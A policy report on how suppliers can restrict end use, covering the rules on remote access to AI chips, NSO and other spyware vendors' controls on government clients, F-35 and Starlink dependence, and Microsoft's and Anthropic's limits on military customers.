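A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced American chip may be able to rent time on one in Malaysia. Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over possible chip smuggling, supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia.

Until November 2026, American export law generally allowed such chip rentals. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that the law covers the export, re-export and transfer of items, and a customer who rents a chip does not receive it. Remote access to controlled technology can still count as an export. An engineer in Beijing who logs in to a server in Malaysia and reads controlled design files may therefore have received an export, while a colleague who uses the same server to train a model has not. Similarly, a foreign customer who sends questions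 to a hosted AI model receives its answers but not its weights.

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS directly regulate remote access to an item when using it remotely "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Senators from both parties had introduced a companion bill in December 2025. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, argues in its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

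An earlier version of the bill, introduced in 2024, stalled in the Senate, and by mid-November 2026 the new version had passed only the House. A weaker proposal, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

On 16 November, without waiting for Congress, the administration released a rule that requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China and other countries under American arms embargoes. The rule took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving such companies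 must also identify their end users.

The rule avoids the legal problem by treating the rental as an end use of the chip, so BIS does not have to call it an export. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed it as "an important step" in Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). BIS (2026) describes the rule as a response to data centres in third countries. The bill would still go further by covering foreign access to controlled items wherever they are, including chips in the United States.

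Much will depend on how well data centre operators know their customers. A Chinese company could rent through a firm in Singapore with a harmless name, much as NUDT bought through CSCC. An operator has one advantage over a company that ships chips or software, because its customer needs continued access. If the operator discovers after a year that a customer is a front, it can close the account the same day. The customer would keep whatever it had already downloaded, which could include the weights of a finished model.

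## Spyware makers' limits on government clients

Spyware is software that secretly copies messages, photographs and location data from a phone. The Israeli company NSO Group sells the best-known example, Pegasus, to governments on the condition that they use it only against terrorism and serious crime. NSO can cut off a client that breaks this condition, as a data centre operator can cut off a customer. It had 60 clients in 40 countries in 2021, according to its *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2021*. Just over half were intelligence agencies, and the rest were police and military bodies.

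### The controls NSO describes

NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023) and its predecessor describe several layers of control.

- **Export licence.** Israel's defence ministry must license Pegasus exports, and NSO says the ministry has refused several applications. The ministry considers human rights, but Israel also has diplomatic interests. Ronen Bergman and Mark Mazzetti reported in *The New York Times* in 2021 that NSO cut off Saudi Arabia after the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, and that the Israeli government encouraged it to resume work there.
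- **Vetting.** NSO scores each country on human rights, the rule of law and corruption, and then scores the particular deal. It has a list of more than 55 countries to which it will not sell. Between May 2020 and April 2021 it rejected about 15 per cent of potential new Pegasus deals over human rights.
- **Contract.** The client promises to use Pegasus only for the "legitimate and lawful prevention and investigation of serious crimes and terrorism". It must obtain any warrant that its own law requires, and must not target people for their political opinions. NSO's definitions specify that exposing a government's wrongdoing is not a threat to national security.
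- **Technical limits.** NSO configures each system to restrict matters such as the number of phones and the countries covered, and the client cannot change these settings. Pegasus also keeps a log of what each operator does, including which phones he targets, which the client cannot alter.
- **Investigation and cutoff.** NSO investigates credible allegations of misuse. It can require retraining, suspend the client, or shut the system down remotely.

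These promises are far more precise than the arms agreement that left American officials unable to say whether a partner had misused an aircraft. The log is also a better record of end use than anything in the arms trade. An auditor with the log could see which phones a client had attacked, which is more than an inspector can learn about use by counting missiles.

However, NSO can read the log only with the client's permission. The contract requires clients to cooperate with investigations. In 2021 NSO wrote that a refusal "shall lead to immediate suspension", but by 2023 it wrote only that one "can result in" suspension. NSO also needs a reason to ask, and it says it cannot see what its clients are doing in real time.

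NSO argues that police and intelligence agencies cannot share live investigations with a private company without risking a leak. This is a good argument against having NSO staff watch operations as they happen, but a weaker one against letting a trusted auditor examine closed cases a year later. NSO lists on-site audits, by its own staff or an independent auditor, among the measures it may impose on riskier clients.

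### How many clients NSO cut off

The table combines the two reports with later figures from *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims*, a news article from January 2026.

| Period | Reports of misuse | Investigations | Clients cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| 2021 to 2023 | 39 | 19 | 6 |
| 2024 | – | 3 | 1 |
| 2025 | No figures published | No figures published | No figures published |

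NSO also says it disconnected five clients between 2016 and mid-2021 after finding misuse, presumably including the one from 2020. Its 2023 report describes the next six as terminated in one place and as "suspended or terminated" in another, so some may have regained access.

NSO dropped six clients, about a tenth of the 60 it had in 2021, and lost $57 million in revenue as a result. It therefore seems to have been fairly willing to drop clients, at least once it had received an allegation. But NSO does not name the clients it dropped, so outsiders cannot check the figures or find out whether those clients just bought a rival product.

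In 2021 NSO said that allegations of misuse over three years amounted to less than 0.5 per cent of the times clients had used Pegasus. This figure does not measure how often clients misused Pegasus, because the spyware hides itself from its targets, and people who do not know they are under surveillance cannot complain about it.

NSO said in its 2023 report that reports of misuse had fallen significantly, and credited its compliance programme. But 39 reports in three years averages 13 a year, slightly more than in 2020. Reports may have surged in 2021 and then declined, which the combined figure would hide. Even a real decline could have happened because researchers were finding fewer infections, not because clients were behaving better.

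### What researchers found on victims' phones

Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, has documented the use of Pegasus against activists, journalists, scientists and politicians. One of its first cases was Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates. In August 2016 he received text messages with a link that promised secrets about torture in Emirati prisons. He sent the messages to Citizen Lab instead of clicking the link. The researchers opened it on their own phone, captured the spyware and connected it to NSO.

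Later versions of Pegasus could infect a phone without the user clicking a link, so researchers had to look for traces in the phone's records. In July 2021, less than three weeks after NSO published its first transparency report, a group of news organisations published the Pegasus Project, with technical help from Amnesty International. They had a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers that they believed NSO's clients had selected. Amnesty examined 67 of the phones and found signs of infection or attempted infection on 37. NSO denied that the list showed Pegasus targets. The traces on the 37 phones are much stronger evidence of an attack than a number's presence on the list, which does not prove that anyone attacked the phone.

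One victim, the Thai activist Jatupat Boonpattararaksa, had his phone infected three times in 2021, according to Amnesty International's *Ruling against NSO Group in Whatsapp case a “momentous win”* (2025). Even when NSO confirms misuse, it says client confidentiality prevents it from telling the victim. Some victims have gone to court instead. Citizen Lab's *Spyware litigation tracker* lists a British case in which the High Court allowed Yahya Assiri to serve a claim on Saudi Arabia over the alleged infection of his devices.

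### What NSO itself operated

In May 2019 NSO used a flaw in WhatsApp's voice calls to install Pegasus on about 1,400 devices. An NSO server sent messages through WhatsApp's California servers 43 times that month, according to *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts* (Rijo, 2026). WhatsApp sued that October. In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled that NSO had broken a federal hacking law, a similar California law and WhatsApp's terms of service.

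NSO has always maintained that its clients operate Pegasus and that it has no access to what they collect. The court papers cast doubt on the first claim. Amnesty International quotes them as showing that NSO itself "installs and extracts" the data. In WhatsApp's account, a client supplied a phone number and NSO's system carried out the remaining steps. *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* (Starks, 2026) quotes NSO's 2024 reply that "the system is operated solely by our clients".

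The two sides may partly disagree about what "operate" means. A client can choose every target while NSO's computers carry out every break-in. In December 2025 Hamilton wrote that NSO's tool had "allowed NSO's clients to surveil Whatsapp's users" (MLex, *NSO loses bid to stay US injunction against installing Pegaus spyware*, 2025). That wording describes the clients as the ones spying, even though NSO was liable for the hacking.

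More evidence came from Poland, where Citizen Lab had found Pegasus on the phones of government critics in 2021. Prosecutors say the previous government used it against 578 people between 2017 and 2022 (Smalley, *NSO Group had ‘full access’ to data collected through spyware*, 2026). In October 2026 they published the results of a technical analysis by Poland's Internal Security Agency. It found that the anti-corruption bureau that ran the surveillance did not have full control of the system and lacked the passwords for many administrator accounts. The prosecutors said the server that infected phones "remained under the manufacturer's exclusive control" (Smalley, *Spyware manufacturer had access to data harvested by former Polish government*, 2026). Investigators also said the manufacturer had sent data to Israel.

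On 2 December Prime Minister Donald Tusk went further and said that NSO "had full access" to the information. Tusk says he was a target, and his political opponents ran the programme, so his word alone would not prove the claim. Starks reports that NSO did not respond. The prosecutors' findings also do not prove that anyone at NSO read the messages. But if NSO controlled the server that infected each phone, it could probably have recorded which phones its clients were attacking. NSO wrote in its 2023 report that Pegasus checks each target against a list of forbidden numbers, so the software could screen targets without NSO reading anyone's messages.

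A vendor also has a reason not to monitor its clients, because it may be liable if it can see misuse and does nothing. NSO's claim that it cannot see what clients do is therefore both an explanation for missing misuse and a legal defence.

### The ban on targeting WhatsApp

In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and about $167 million in punitive damages. That October Judge Hamilton cut the punitive damages to nine times the compensation, or about $4 million, and permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. NSO had warned that a ban could "force NSO out of business". After the ruling, Satter reported for Reuters, NSO said the ban did not apply to its clients, who would continue to use its technology. But the injunction also bars NSO from developing or selling tools that interact with WhatsApp without permission, so NSO cannot lawfully give its clients a new way to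 break into WhatsApp.

*NSO seeks to overturn WhatsApp case, saying it is ‘catastrophic’* (Smalley, 2025) reports that NSO appealed in November 2025, claiming "catastrophic" harm. The appeal challenges the liability ruling, the injunction and the damages. Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during the appeal. *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026), a page by the Knight Institute, a free speech organisation that filed a brief in May 2026, lists the written arguments as still under way.

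On 8 June 2026 WhatsApp accused NSO of breaking the ban by trying to trick people into clicking malicious links. Its evidence came from one investigator at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, who had found 23 new accounts. He said they matched technical patterns that Meta had previously linked to NSO's testing, but WhatsApp would not reveal the exact patterns. On 16 October Hamilton declined to hold NSO in contempt because WhatsApp had not provided "clear and convincing evidence", but she did not find that NSO had obeyed the ban.

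WhatsApp kept its methods secret because spyware makers could use them to avoid detection. Apple dropped its lawsuit against NSO in 2024 over a similar worry, according to Smalley's *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (2026). But a judge can hardly punish a company based only on a statement from its opponent's employee. An outsider that detects a breach may therefore be unable to prove it in court without revealing how it would detect the next one.

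### Hacking Team, Paragon, Cellebrite and Intellexa

Hacking Team, a company in Milan, said that it reviewed its clients and would not supply governments that abused human rights. In February 2014 Citizen Lab reported that Hacking Team's spyware had targeted journalists at an Ethiopian broadcaster based abroad, and a year later it reported new attempts to target them. In July 2015 a hacker published about 400 gigabytes of the company's files. Emails in the files showed that Hacking Team had suspended support for Ethiopia after the second report, but had then discussed a new contract with closer supervision. The files also included a €480,000 invoice to Sudan's security service. Hacking Team had told UN investigators that it had no current business in Sudan, which may have been literally true, because it had suspended that account a few months earlier.

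Paragon, an Israeli rival of NSO, acted faster. In January 2025 WhatsApp warned about 90 users that Paragon's spyware had targeted them. They included Francesco Cancellato, the editor of an Italian news site, and activists who rescue migrants at sea. Within about a week, reports emerged that Paragon had cut off its Italian clients, which were the country's foreign and domestic intelligence agencies. Paragon later said that it had offered Italy a way to check whether anyone had used the spyware against Cancellato, and that it ended the contracts because Italy declined. But Italy's parliamentary intelligence committee said that the two sides had agreed to end the contracts. The committee found that the agencies had lawfully monitored some of the activists, but it found no evidence that they had targeted Cancellato.

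If Paragon's account is correct, its decision to end the Italian contracts is the best example of a vendor enforcing a client's duty to cooperate. Italy's refusal is understandable, since few intelligence agencies would want a foreign company to examine their records. But Paragon could end the contracts without proving that Italy had done anything wrong.

Cellebrite, another Israeli company, sells equipment that unlocks phones in police custody, so its products are not spyware in the usual sense. In December 2024 Amnesty reported that Serbian authorities had used Cellebrite's tools to open the phones of journalists and activists, and then installed spyware on some of them. About ten weeks later, Cellebrite said it had stopped the "relevant customers" in Serbia, which it did not name, from using its products.

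Intellexa, which makes the Predator spyware, seems to have been the spyware maker best able to see what its clients were doing. In 2025 Amnesty published evidence, including a leaked training video, that Intellexa staff could log in to clients' systems remotely. But outsiders exposed the misuse of Predator in Greece in 2022. Citizen Lab confirmed an infection on a journalist's phone, and technicians at the European Parliament found an attempt to infect the phone of an opposition leader. Intellexa is not known to have cut off any client over the affair. Remote access gave it a chance to notice misuse, but it also needed a reason to act.

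### Whether vendors find misuse before outsiders do

Outsiders found the misuse first in all of these public cases. But the public would be unlikely to hear about a case that a vendor found and dealt with quietly, so the record is biased against vendors.

NSO's own figures are useful here because they include cases that never became public. In 2020 outsiders prompted all but one of its 12 reviews of alleged misuse. NSO says the "vast majority" of allegations in its next reporting period also came from outside. NSO may have discovered serious misuse itself in the remaining 2020 case, but its report does not describe that case separately. NSO also says it dropped some clients after its regular vetting revealed new political or human rights risks. That counts in its favour, but in those cases it was acting on risks rather than discovering abuse.

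NSO relies more on outsiders to detect misuse than American arms monitoring does. It generally opens a client's log after an allegation, whereas American embassy teams look for missing equipment whether or not anyone has complained. If NSO regularly read a random sample of each client's log, it would probably find more misuse itself. It would also lose clients that refused to be audited, and some of them would buy from a less scrupulous vendor.

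### Government controls on the spyware trade

In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement added "intrusion software" to its list of dual-use goods. The control covers the systems that create, deliver and run spyware, but not the code on the victim's phone, so a traveller with an infected phone does not need an export licence.

Security researchers objected when the United States proposed its own version of the Wassenaar Arrangement's spyware control in 2015, because they share similar tools to find and fix software flaws. The Wassenaar states added exemptions in 2017, and the American rule took effect in 2022. The European Union had already adopted the control, and Italy gave Hacking Team a broad export licence, which it revoked in 2016 after the company's files leaked. Israel is not a member of the arrangement but licenses spyware exports under its own law. Licensing lets a government refuse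 a sale, but it does little to protect journalists if the government approves clients who would spy on them.

The United States put NSO and another Israeli firm, Candiru, on its Entity List in November 2021, with a presumption that it would deny licences to supply them, according to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021). The listing restricts the American technology NSO can buy but does not forbid it to sell Pegasus. CTech's *Endgame for Pegasus?* reports that NSO lost money for years afterwards and restructured about $500 million of debt before roughly breaking even again. In October 2025 a group of American investors agreed to buy it for several tens of millions of dollars.

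The new owners appointed David Friedman, President Trump's former ambassador to Israel, as chairman, and NSO has lobbied to get off the list. In June 2026, The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026) still described it as blacklisted. Intellexa has had more success. The United States listed it in 2023 and imposed financial sanctions in 2024, but around the end of 2025 it lifted the sanctions on three executives linked to the company, as *Spyware firm NSO's chief steps down as U.S. lifts sanctions* (2026) reports. A blacklist can hurt a vendor badly, but the vendor can try to get off it by lobbying as well as by behaving better.

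France and Britain launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to agree on rules for the trade in commercial hacking tools. In April 2025 more than 20 states backed a voluntary code on how governments should regulate and use them. NSO has long called for international standards, and it promoted its part in the process in its January 2026 transparency report. Civil society groups objected that vendors were using such initiatives to repair their reputations, according to The Record's *Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking*. Negotiators have good reason to consult the companies that know how the products work, but a vendor's attendance is weak evidence of how it behaves. The same report in which NSO promoted its participation omitted the figures on investigations and cutoffs that its earlier reports had included.

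## Spare parts, updates and remote shut-off as leverage

NSO can shut down a client's Pegasus system remotely, but nobody has shown that an arms maker can do the same to a fighter jet. The maker's leverage comes from sustainment, meaning the spare parts, repairs, software updates and data that keep a weapon working. A hidden switch would work at once and without warning, whereas withholding parts usually takes effect only as the weapon wears out, which gives the buyer time to look for substitutes.

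### What an F-35 needs from the United States

In early March 2025 the United States stopped sending Ukraine weapons and intelligence. European newspapers then began asking whether Washington could also switch off the F-35, the American stealth fighter that many of its allies fly. Belgium's chief of defence said he had no indication that this was possible. The Swiss defence ministry said that nobody could block the jet by interfering with its electronics from outside. On 18 March the Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme said "There is no kill switch" (Breaking Defense, 2025).

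The office added that "well-established agreements" give every operator what it needs to fly and maintain the jet, according to Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch*, on the manufacturer's website. That does not say what would happen if the United States stopped honouring the agreements. TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, from a defence news site, also found no evidence of a switch but described how much most foreign operators depend on American support:

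| What the jet needs | Who controls it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Spare parts | Mainly the US government and American contractors | The operator uses up its stock, then strips some jets to repair others |
| Repairs to sealed electronics | Designated facilities, often abroad | Faulty units stay broken |
| Mission data, such as details of enemy air defences | Facilities in the United States, under US policy | The jet can fly, but an enemy can detect it and shoot it down more easily |
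| The network that handles logistics and loads mission data | The F-35 programme, under American control | Maintenance and mission planning suffer |

This dependence is well established, but nobody knows how long an air force could keep its F-35s flying without American support. TWZ expects the fleet to become unusable fairly soon but gives no figure. The idea that the United States could ground jets by sending bad data through the network is conjecture. TWZ notes that doing so would breach the contract and could endanger other countries' F-35s. Foreign air forces would have trouble proving that no remote shut-off switch exists, since they cannot open the sealed units.

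Some buyers tried to reduce this dependence. Britain asked for its own laboratory to program mission data, but the United States gave a final refusal in 2009, according to the aviation writer Bill Sweetman. Israel negotiated the right to operate outside the network, install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance, though it still needs parts from abroad.

In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme, mainly for buying Russian air defence missiles. Turkey had not yet received any jets, and the United States withheld aircraft and parts that Turkey had already paid for.

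Justin Bronk, of the think tank RUSI, responded to the European worries by saying that the F-35 is not the main problem for a country that also relies on American satellites, targeting and munitions. Replacing only the jet would leave such a country almost as dependent on the United States as before.

### Iran's F-14s after 1979

Iran kept American fighters flying for decades without American support. It received 79 F-14s in the 1970s, along with ten years of spare parts, Phoenix long-range missiles and pilot training, according to Michigan Public's *Airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s, ending a long, strange saga* (2026). After the 1979 revolution, the American technicians left, and President Carter imposed sanctions partly to keep F-14 parts out of the country.

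The embargo did not keep Iran's F-14s out of the war with Iraq. Iranian crews soon had the jets working again after Iraq invaded in September 1980. Farzin Nadimi, of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, estimates that Iran kept 20 to 30 operational during the eight-year war, or 25 to 38 per cent of the original fleet. Estimates of the number of Iraqi aircraft the F-14s shot down range from just over 100, in Task & Purpose, to more than 160.

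Iran kept some of its F-14s flying partly by taking parts from the rest of the fleet. It also bought parts through brokers and front companies. In 1985 American authorities arrested eight people while investigating the alleged theft of F-14 parts from an aircraft carrier, the USS *Kitty Hawk*. When the US Navy retired its last F-14s in 2006, the Pentagon was still worried enough about smuggling that it had the aircraft shredded instead of storing them in the desert.

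Iranian engineers also copied some components. After the air force fired almost all its Phoenix missiles, the engineers adapted the Hawk, an American ground-launched missile, for the jets to carry. Nadimi says this drive for self-sufficiency helped Iran's missile and drone programmes. The embargo may therefore have contributed a little to the Shahed drones that Russia later copied.

By the 2010s most of the F-14s were in limited service or grounded. Tom Cooper, an Austrian aviation analyst, believes about ten could still fly when Israel began bombing them in 2026, 47 years after the revolution. These counts are rough. An American satellite photographed 11 F-14s in the open at Isfahan in January 1984, and The Space Review presumes many more were inside shelters. A photograph also cannot show whether a parked jet works, and Cooper thinks some of the aircraft Israel hit were wooden decoys.

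An F-35 operator cut off from its supplier probably could not keep its jets flying nearly as long as Iran did. Iran started with a large stock of parts and a jet that did not depend on a foreign computer network. TWZ considers smuggling F-35 parts extremely difficult, if not impossible, because even the smallest have to be so precise.

### A week without American intelligence

Ukraine could not stockpile missile warnings as it could shells and rockets. The United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine in March 2025 and lifted the pause on 11 March. *U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Ukraine Suspension and Restoration* (Okrainec, 2025) dates the start of the pause to 3 March, while Kyiv Independent's *US intelligence sharing pause affects Russian aerial strikes warnings, NYT reports* dates it to 5 March.

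Ukrainian forces felt the effects within days. An officer in Russia's Kursk region, part of which Ukraine had captured, said 3 March was the last time he received American coordinates for a long-range drone strike, according to the Daily Herald. Another said coordinates for HIMARS rocket strikes had stopped too, which would let Russia move supplies closer to the front. The pause also affected warnings of Russian missiles and drones.

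Russia advanced quickly in Kursk during the pause. By 12 March it had retaken just over 70 per cent of the 514 square miles Ukraine had held there at its peak, according to the Washington Examiner's *Did the US intel and military support pause lead to Russia's Kursk* (2025). But Ukraine had been losing ground there since the previous August. George Barros, of the Institute for the Study of War, cautioned that "correlation is not causation". Kasapoğlu, at the Hudson Institute, said the pause appeared to have hindered Ukraine's forces.

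The Belfer Center notes that the United States wanted to push Ukraine into negotiations, and that it resumed sharing after Ukraine agreed to a 30-day ceasefire. The pressure seems to have worked within about a week, and it was not a response to any breach of Ukraine's promises about American weapons.

### Starlink and the disputed events of 2022

Starlink is a satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Ukraine's army uses it to communicate and to control drones, through terminals about the size of a pizza box. SpaceX can limit the service by area, by terminal or by how fast a terminal is moving.

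Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk said that Musk had secretly ordered engineers to turn off Starlink coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast, and that Ukrainian sea drones on their way to attack the Russian fleet then lost their signal and washed ashore. Musk replied that the areas "were not activated" and that SpaceX "did not deactivate anything", according to TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*.

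Hetzner (2023) reports in *Elon Musk's biography author Walter Isaacson is already forced to correct one* that Isaacson conceded he had mistaken an existing policy for a decision made on the night of the Ukrainian attack. Musk had refused an emergency request to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea. A correction in *The Washington Post*, quoted in Jalopnik's *Musk Turned Off Starlink In Crimea Before Ukraine Attack On Russia*, said that Musk had "already disabled" coverage there before the attack. It remains unclear whether Starlink had ever covered Crimea.

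Musk said agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in "a major act of war". Mykhailo Podolyak, a Ukrainian presidential adviser, replied that the surviving ships later fired missiles at Ukrainian cities. According to Isaacson, the Ukrainians had not known about the limit, so they could hardly have planned around it.

A second case is more serious if the reports are right. Daily Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025) carries a Reuters investigation in which three people said Musk ordered a shut-off over parts of the Kherson region in late September 2022. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Ukrainian drones lost their connection, and troops failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav, though Ukraine later recaptured the town. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not specify any errors. Zadorozhnyy's *Musk ordered Starlink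 shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports* quotes Musk's earlier promise, made in March 2025, that Starlink "will never turn off its terminals".

SpaceX openly limited how Ukraine used Starlink. In February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that the company had never intended Ukraine to use it "for offensive purposes" and had taken steps, which she did not specify, to prevent such use.

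### Smuggled terminals and the whitelist

Russian forces also used Starlink, although SpaceX did not sell it to them. They bought terminals through unofficial importers and activated them with accounts registered in third countries, often in Europe (Nordsint, 2026). By late 2025 they were attaching terminals to attack drones, which could then hit targets up to 80 kilometres behind the front. On 26 January 2026 a Starlink-guided drone circled over Kyiv for several hours, according to *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (Khimich, 2026).

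In response, SpaceX began to disconnect terminals that moved faster than about 75 to 90 kilometres an hour, just below the cruising speed of Russia's fixed-wing attack drones. From 2 February, a terminal in Ukraine also had to be on a whitelist of approved devices, which Ukraine draws up. SpaceX blocks all other terminals there. Soldiers register their terminals through a military system called DELTA, and civilians can register theirs at a local service centre.

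Both sides reported serious disruption among Russian troops. TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions* quotes a Moscow politician who complained of "a hellish mess" and a Ukrainian defence adviser who called it "a disaster" for Russia. Euromaidan Press (2026) reports that Ukrainian forces retook 201 square kilometres between 11 and 15 February, and attributes the gains to the outage.

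But Russian troops were still advancing elsewhere. OSW (2026), a Polish research centre, reported gains in Kostiantynivka and around Kupiansk just after the cut-off. Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*, expected inconvenience but no collapse of command, because Russian units still had radios and fibre-optic cables. The effect on drones may have lasted longer. A month later, a BBC military analyst told The Moscow Times (2026) that Russia had lost the ability to guide medium- and long-range attack drones through Starlink.

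The shut-off also caused problems for Ukrainians. Some of their army's terminals had never gone through official channels, so SpaceX could not easily tell them from smuggled ones. A soldier said that some unregistered military terminals had stopped working. Ukraine updated the list only once a day at first, so a newly registered unit might have to wait.

Russians tried to get around the whitelist by recruiting Ukrainians to register terminals for them. Khimich reports that one Russian agent registered more than 1,000. The whitelist had the same weakness as an end-use certificate, because a genuine registration can hide a false user. Khimich argues that no service open to millions of civilians can reliably keep out military users, so the operator must either restrict civilians or accept some abuse. The whitelist restricted civilians somewhat and still allowed some abuse.

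### The speed caps of October and November 2026

Ukraine's own drones kept flying after the February speed limit took effect because they had access to Starshield, SpaceX's military version of Starlink, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026). That exemption gave the United States a way to pressure Ukraine.

On 14 October Ukrainian drones began to lose their Starshield connection above 160 kilometres an hour. The next day they lost it at 60 to 80, before the limit rose again. Two US officials and a Western official said the order to limit the service had come from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). President Trump was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries, which he blamed for high fuel prices. A senior US official said the president had never made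 such a request. Musk said the US government controls Starshield and decides on any limits.

The speed limits on Ukraine's Starlink connections were lifted on 24 October, after commanders had reported lost drones and disrupted missions (Blann and Morton, 2026, *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown*). The cap was back by 12 November (Zoria, 2026, *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links*). President Zelensky said that SpaceX had denied any restriction and blamed a technical problem, but he did not believe the company. American senators demanded to know who had ordered the limits.

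The cap especially hurt Ukraine's air defences. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) quotes Zelensky as saying that interceptor drones lost their link above 100 miles an hour, so they could not catch Russia's jet-powered drones, which were hitting electrical substations as a result. The cap was probably not the only reason for the damage. Ukraine's prime minister expected Russia to launch up to 6,500 jet-powered drones in November, 12 times as many as in August.

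The speed cap was poorly suited to stopping the refinery strikes, if that was what the White House wanted. Ukrainian drones used Starshield for guidance over Ukrainian territory, and the refineries are in Russia. Kyiv had sought American approval to use Starlink there, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump's Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*. A speed limit also applies equally to a drone attacking an ammunition depot and one protecting a power station.

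### Whether buyers look for other suppliers

Suppliers have the most leverage when they provide services that buyers need every day and cannot store, but cutting off those services also does the most immediate harm to civilians and allies. A supplier may be unable to cut off just one user or one use. The British government argued similarly in court that it could not withhold F-35 parts only from Israel.

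Using this leverage also gives other buyers a reason to reduce their dependence. In March 2025 Canada's prime minister said he was reviewing his country's F-35 contract, and Portugal's defence minister expressed similar doubts. Gizmodo points out that neither mentioned a kill switch. They were worried about relations with the United States, which the Pentagon's denial did not address. Turkey went further and developed its own stealth fighter, the Kaan, which first flew in 2024. Ukraine began looking for alternatives to Starlink within days of the first cap, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). The US military also fears that AI suppliers could disable their models.

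A review may not lead to cancellation, however, and replacing the F-35 would be slow. Bronk thinks Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without it. In early 2025 Lockheed Martin still expected about 600 F-35s to be based in Europe by 2035. After Russia was cut off from Starlink, it considered Chinese satellites and its own Gazprom network, but Russian commentators admitted that nothing available was as good.

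The threat of a cut-off may restrain buyers even if the supplier never carries it out. An air force that will need parts next year has a reason not to provoke the country that makes them. This effect is hard to test, because governments that hold back seldom say why. Ukraine's refinery strikes provide a little evidence. In October 2026 American officials threatened to stop sharing intelligence on Russian missile launches, and Trump declared an energy ceasefire. Several days passed without a recorded Ukrainian strike on a refinery, although Russia disputes this. The speed cap began on 14 October, and Ukraine resumed its strikes the next day.

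## AI developers' limits on military customers: Microsoft and Anthropic

A company that runs a cloud service or an AI model for a government can often cut the customer off in minutes, but it first has to know what the customer is doing. Microsoft could switch off the Israeli military's storage, but it relied on a newspaper to learn what the storage apparently held. Anthropic could not see how the US military was using its model, and it lost the customer when it refused to drop two limits on use.

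### The phone calls on Microsoft's servers

On 6 August 2025, *The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. According to the newspaper, Microsoft's Dutch data centres held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July, some of which may not have been phone calls. Sources in the unit said officers had used the recordings to research air strike targets.

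Microsoft had already looked into Israel's use of its technology after complaints from employees and the public. Microsoft (2025) announced in May that it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm. It said it had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI services to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service. The ministry had agreed to the same terms as other customers, which forbid using Microsoft's cloud and AI services to harm people in any way the law prohibits.

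Microsoft also said in the announcement that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, and that it could not see into the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply. The review's finding of "no evidence" therefore did not rule out misuse on those systems.

After the *Guardian* article, Microsoft acknowledged that its standard terms prohibited the use the newspaper had described, and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including details of the ministry's use of cloud storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had disabled specified cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

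### What Microsoft could learn without reading the files

Microsoft's investigators examined the company's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages. They did not listen to any calls. Smith said Microsoft does not open customers' content in this type of investigation. He thanked *The Guardian*, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

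According to Smith, Microsoft was therefore held back by its promises to customers. Spyware vendors make a similar argument about their clients' secrecy, but Microsoft's is more persuasive because hospitals, banks and governments keep confidential files on its servers, and few would stay if the company opened those files whenever somebody made an accusation.

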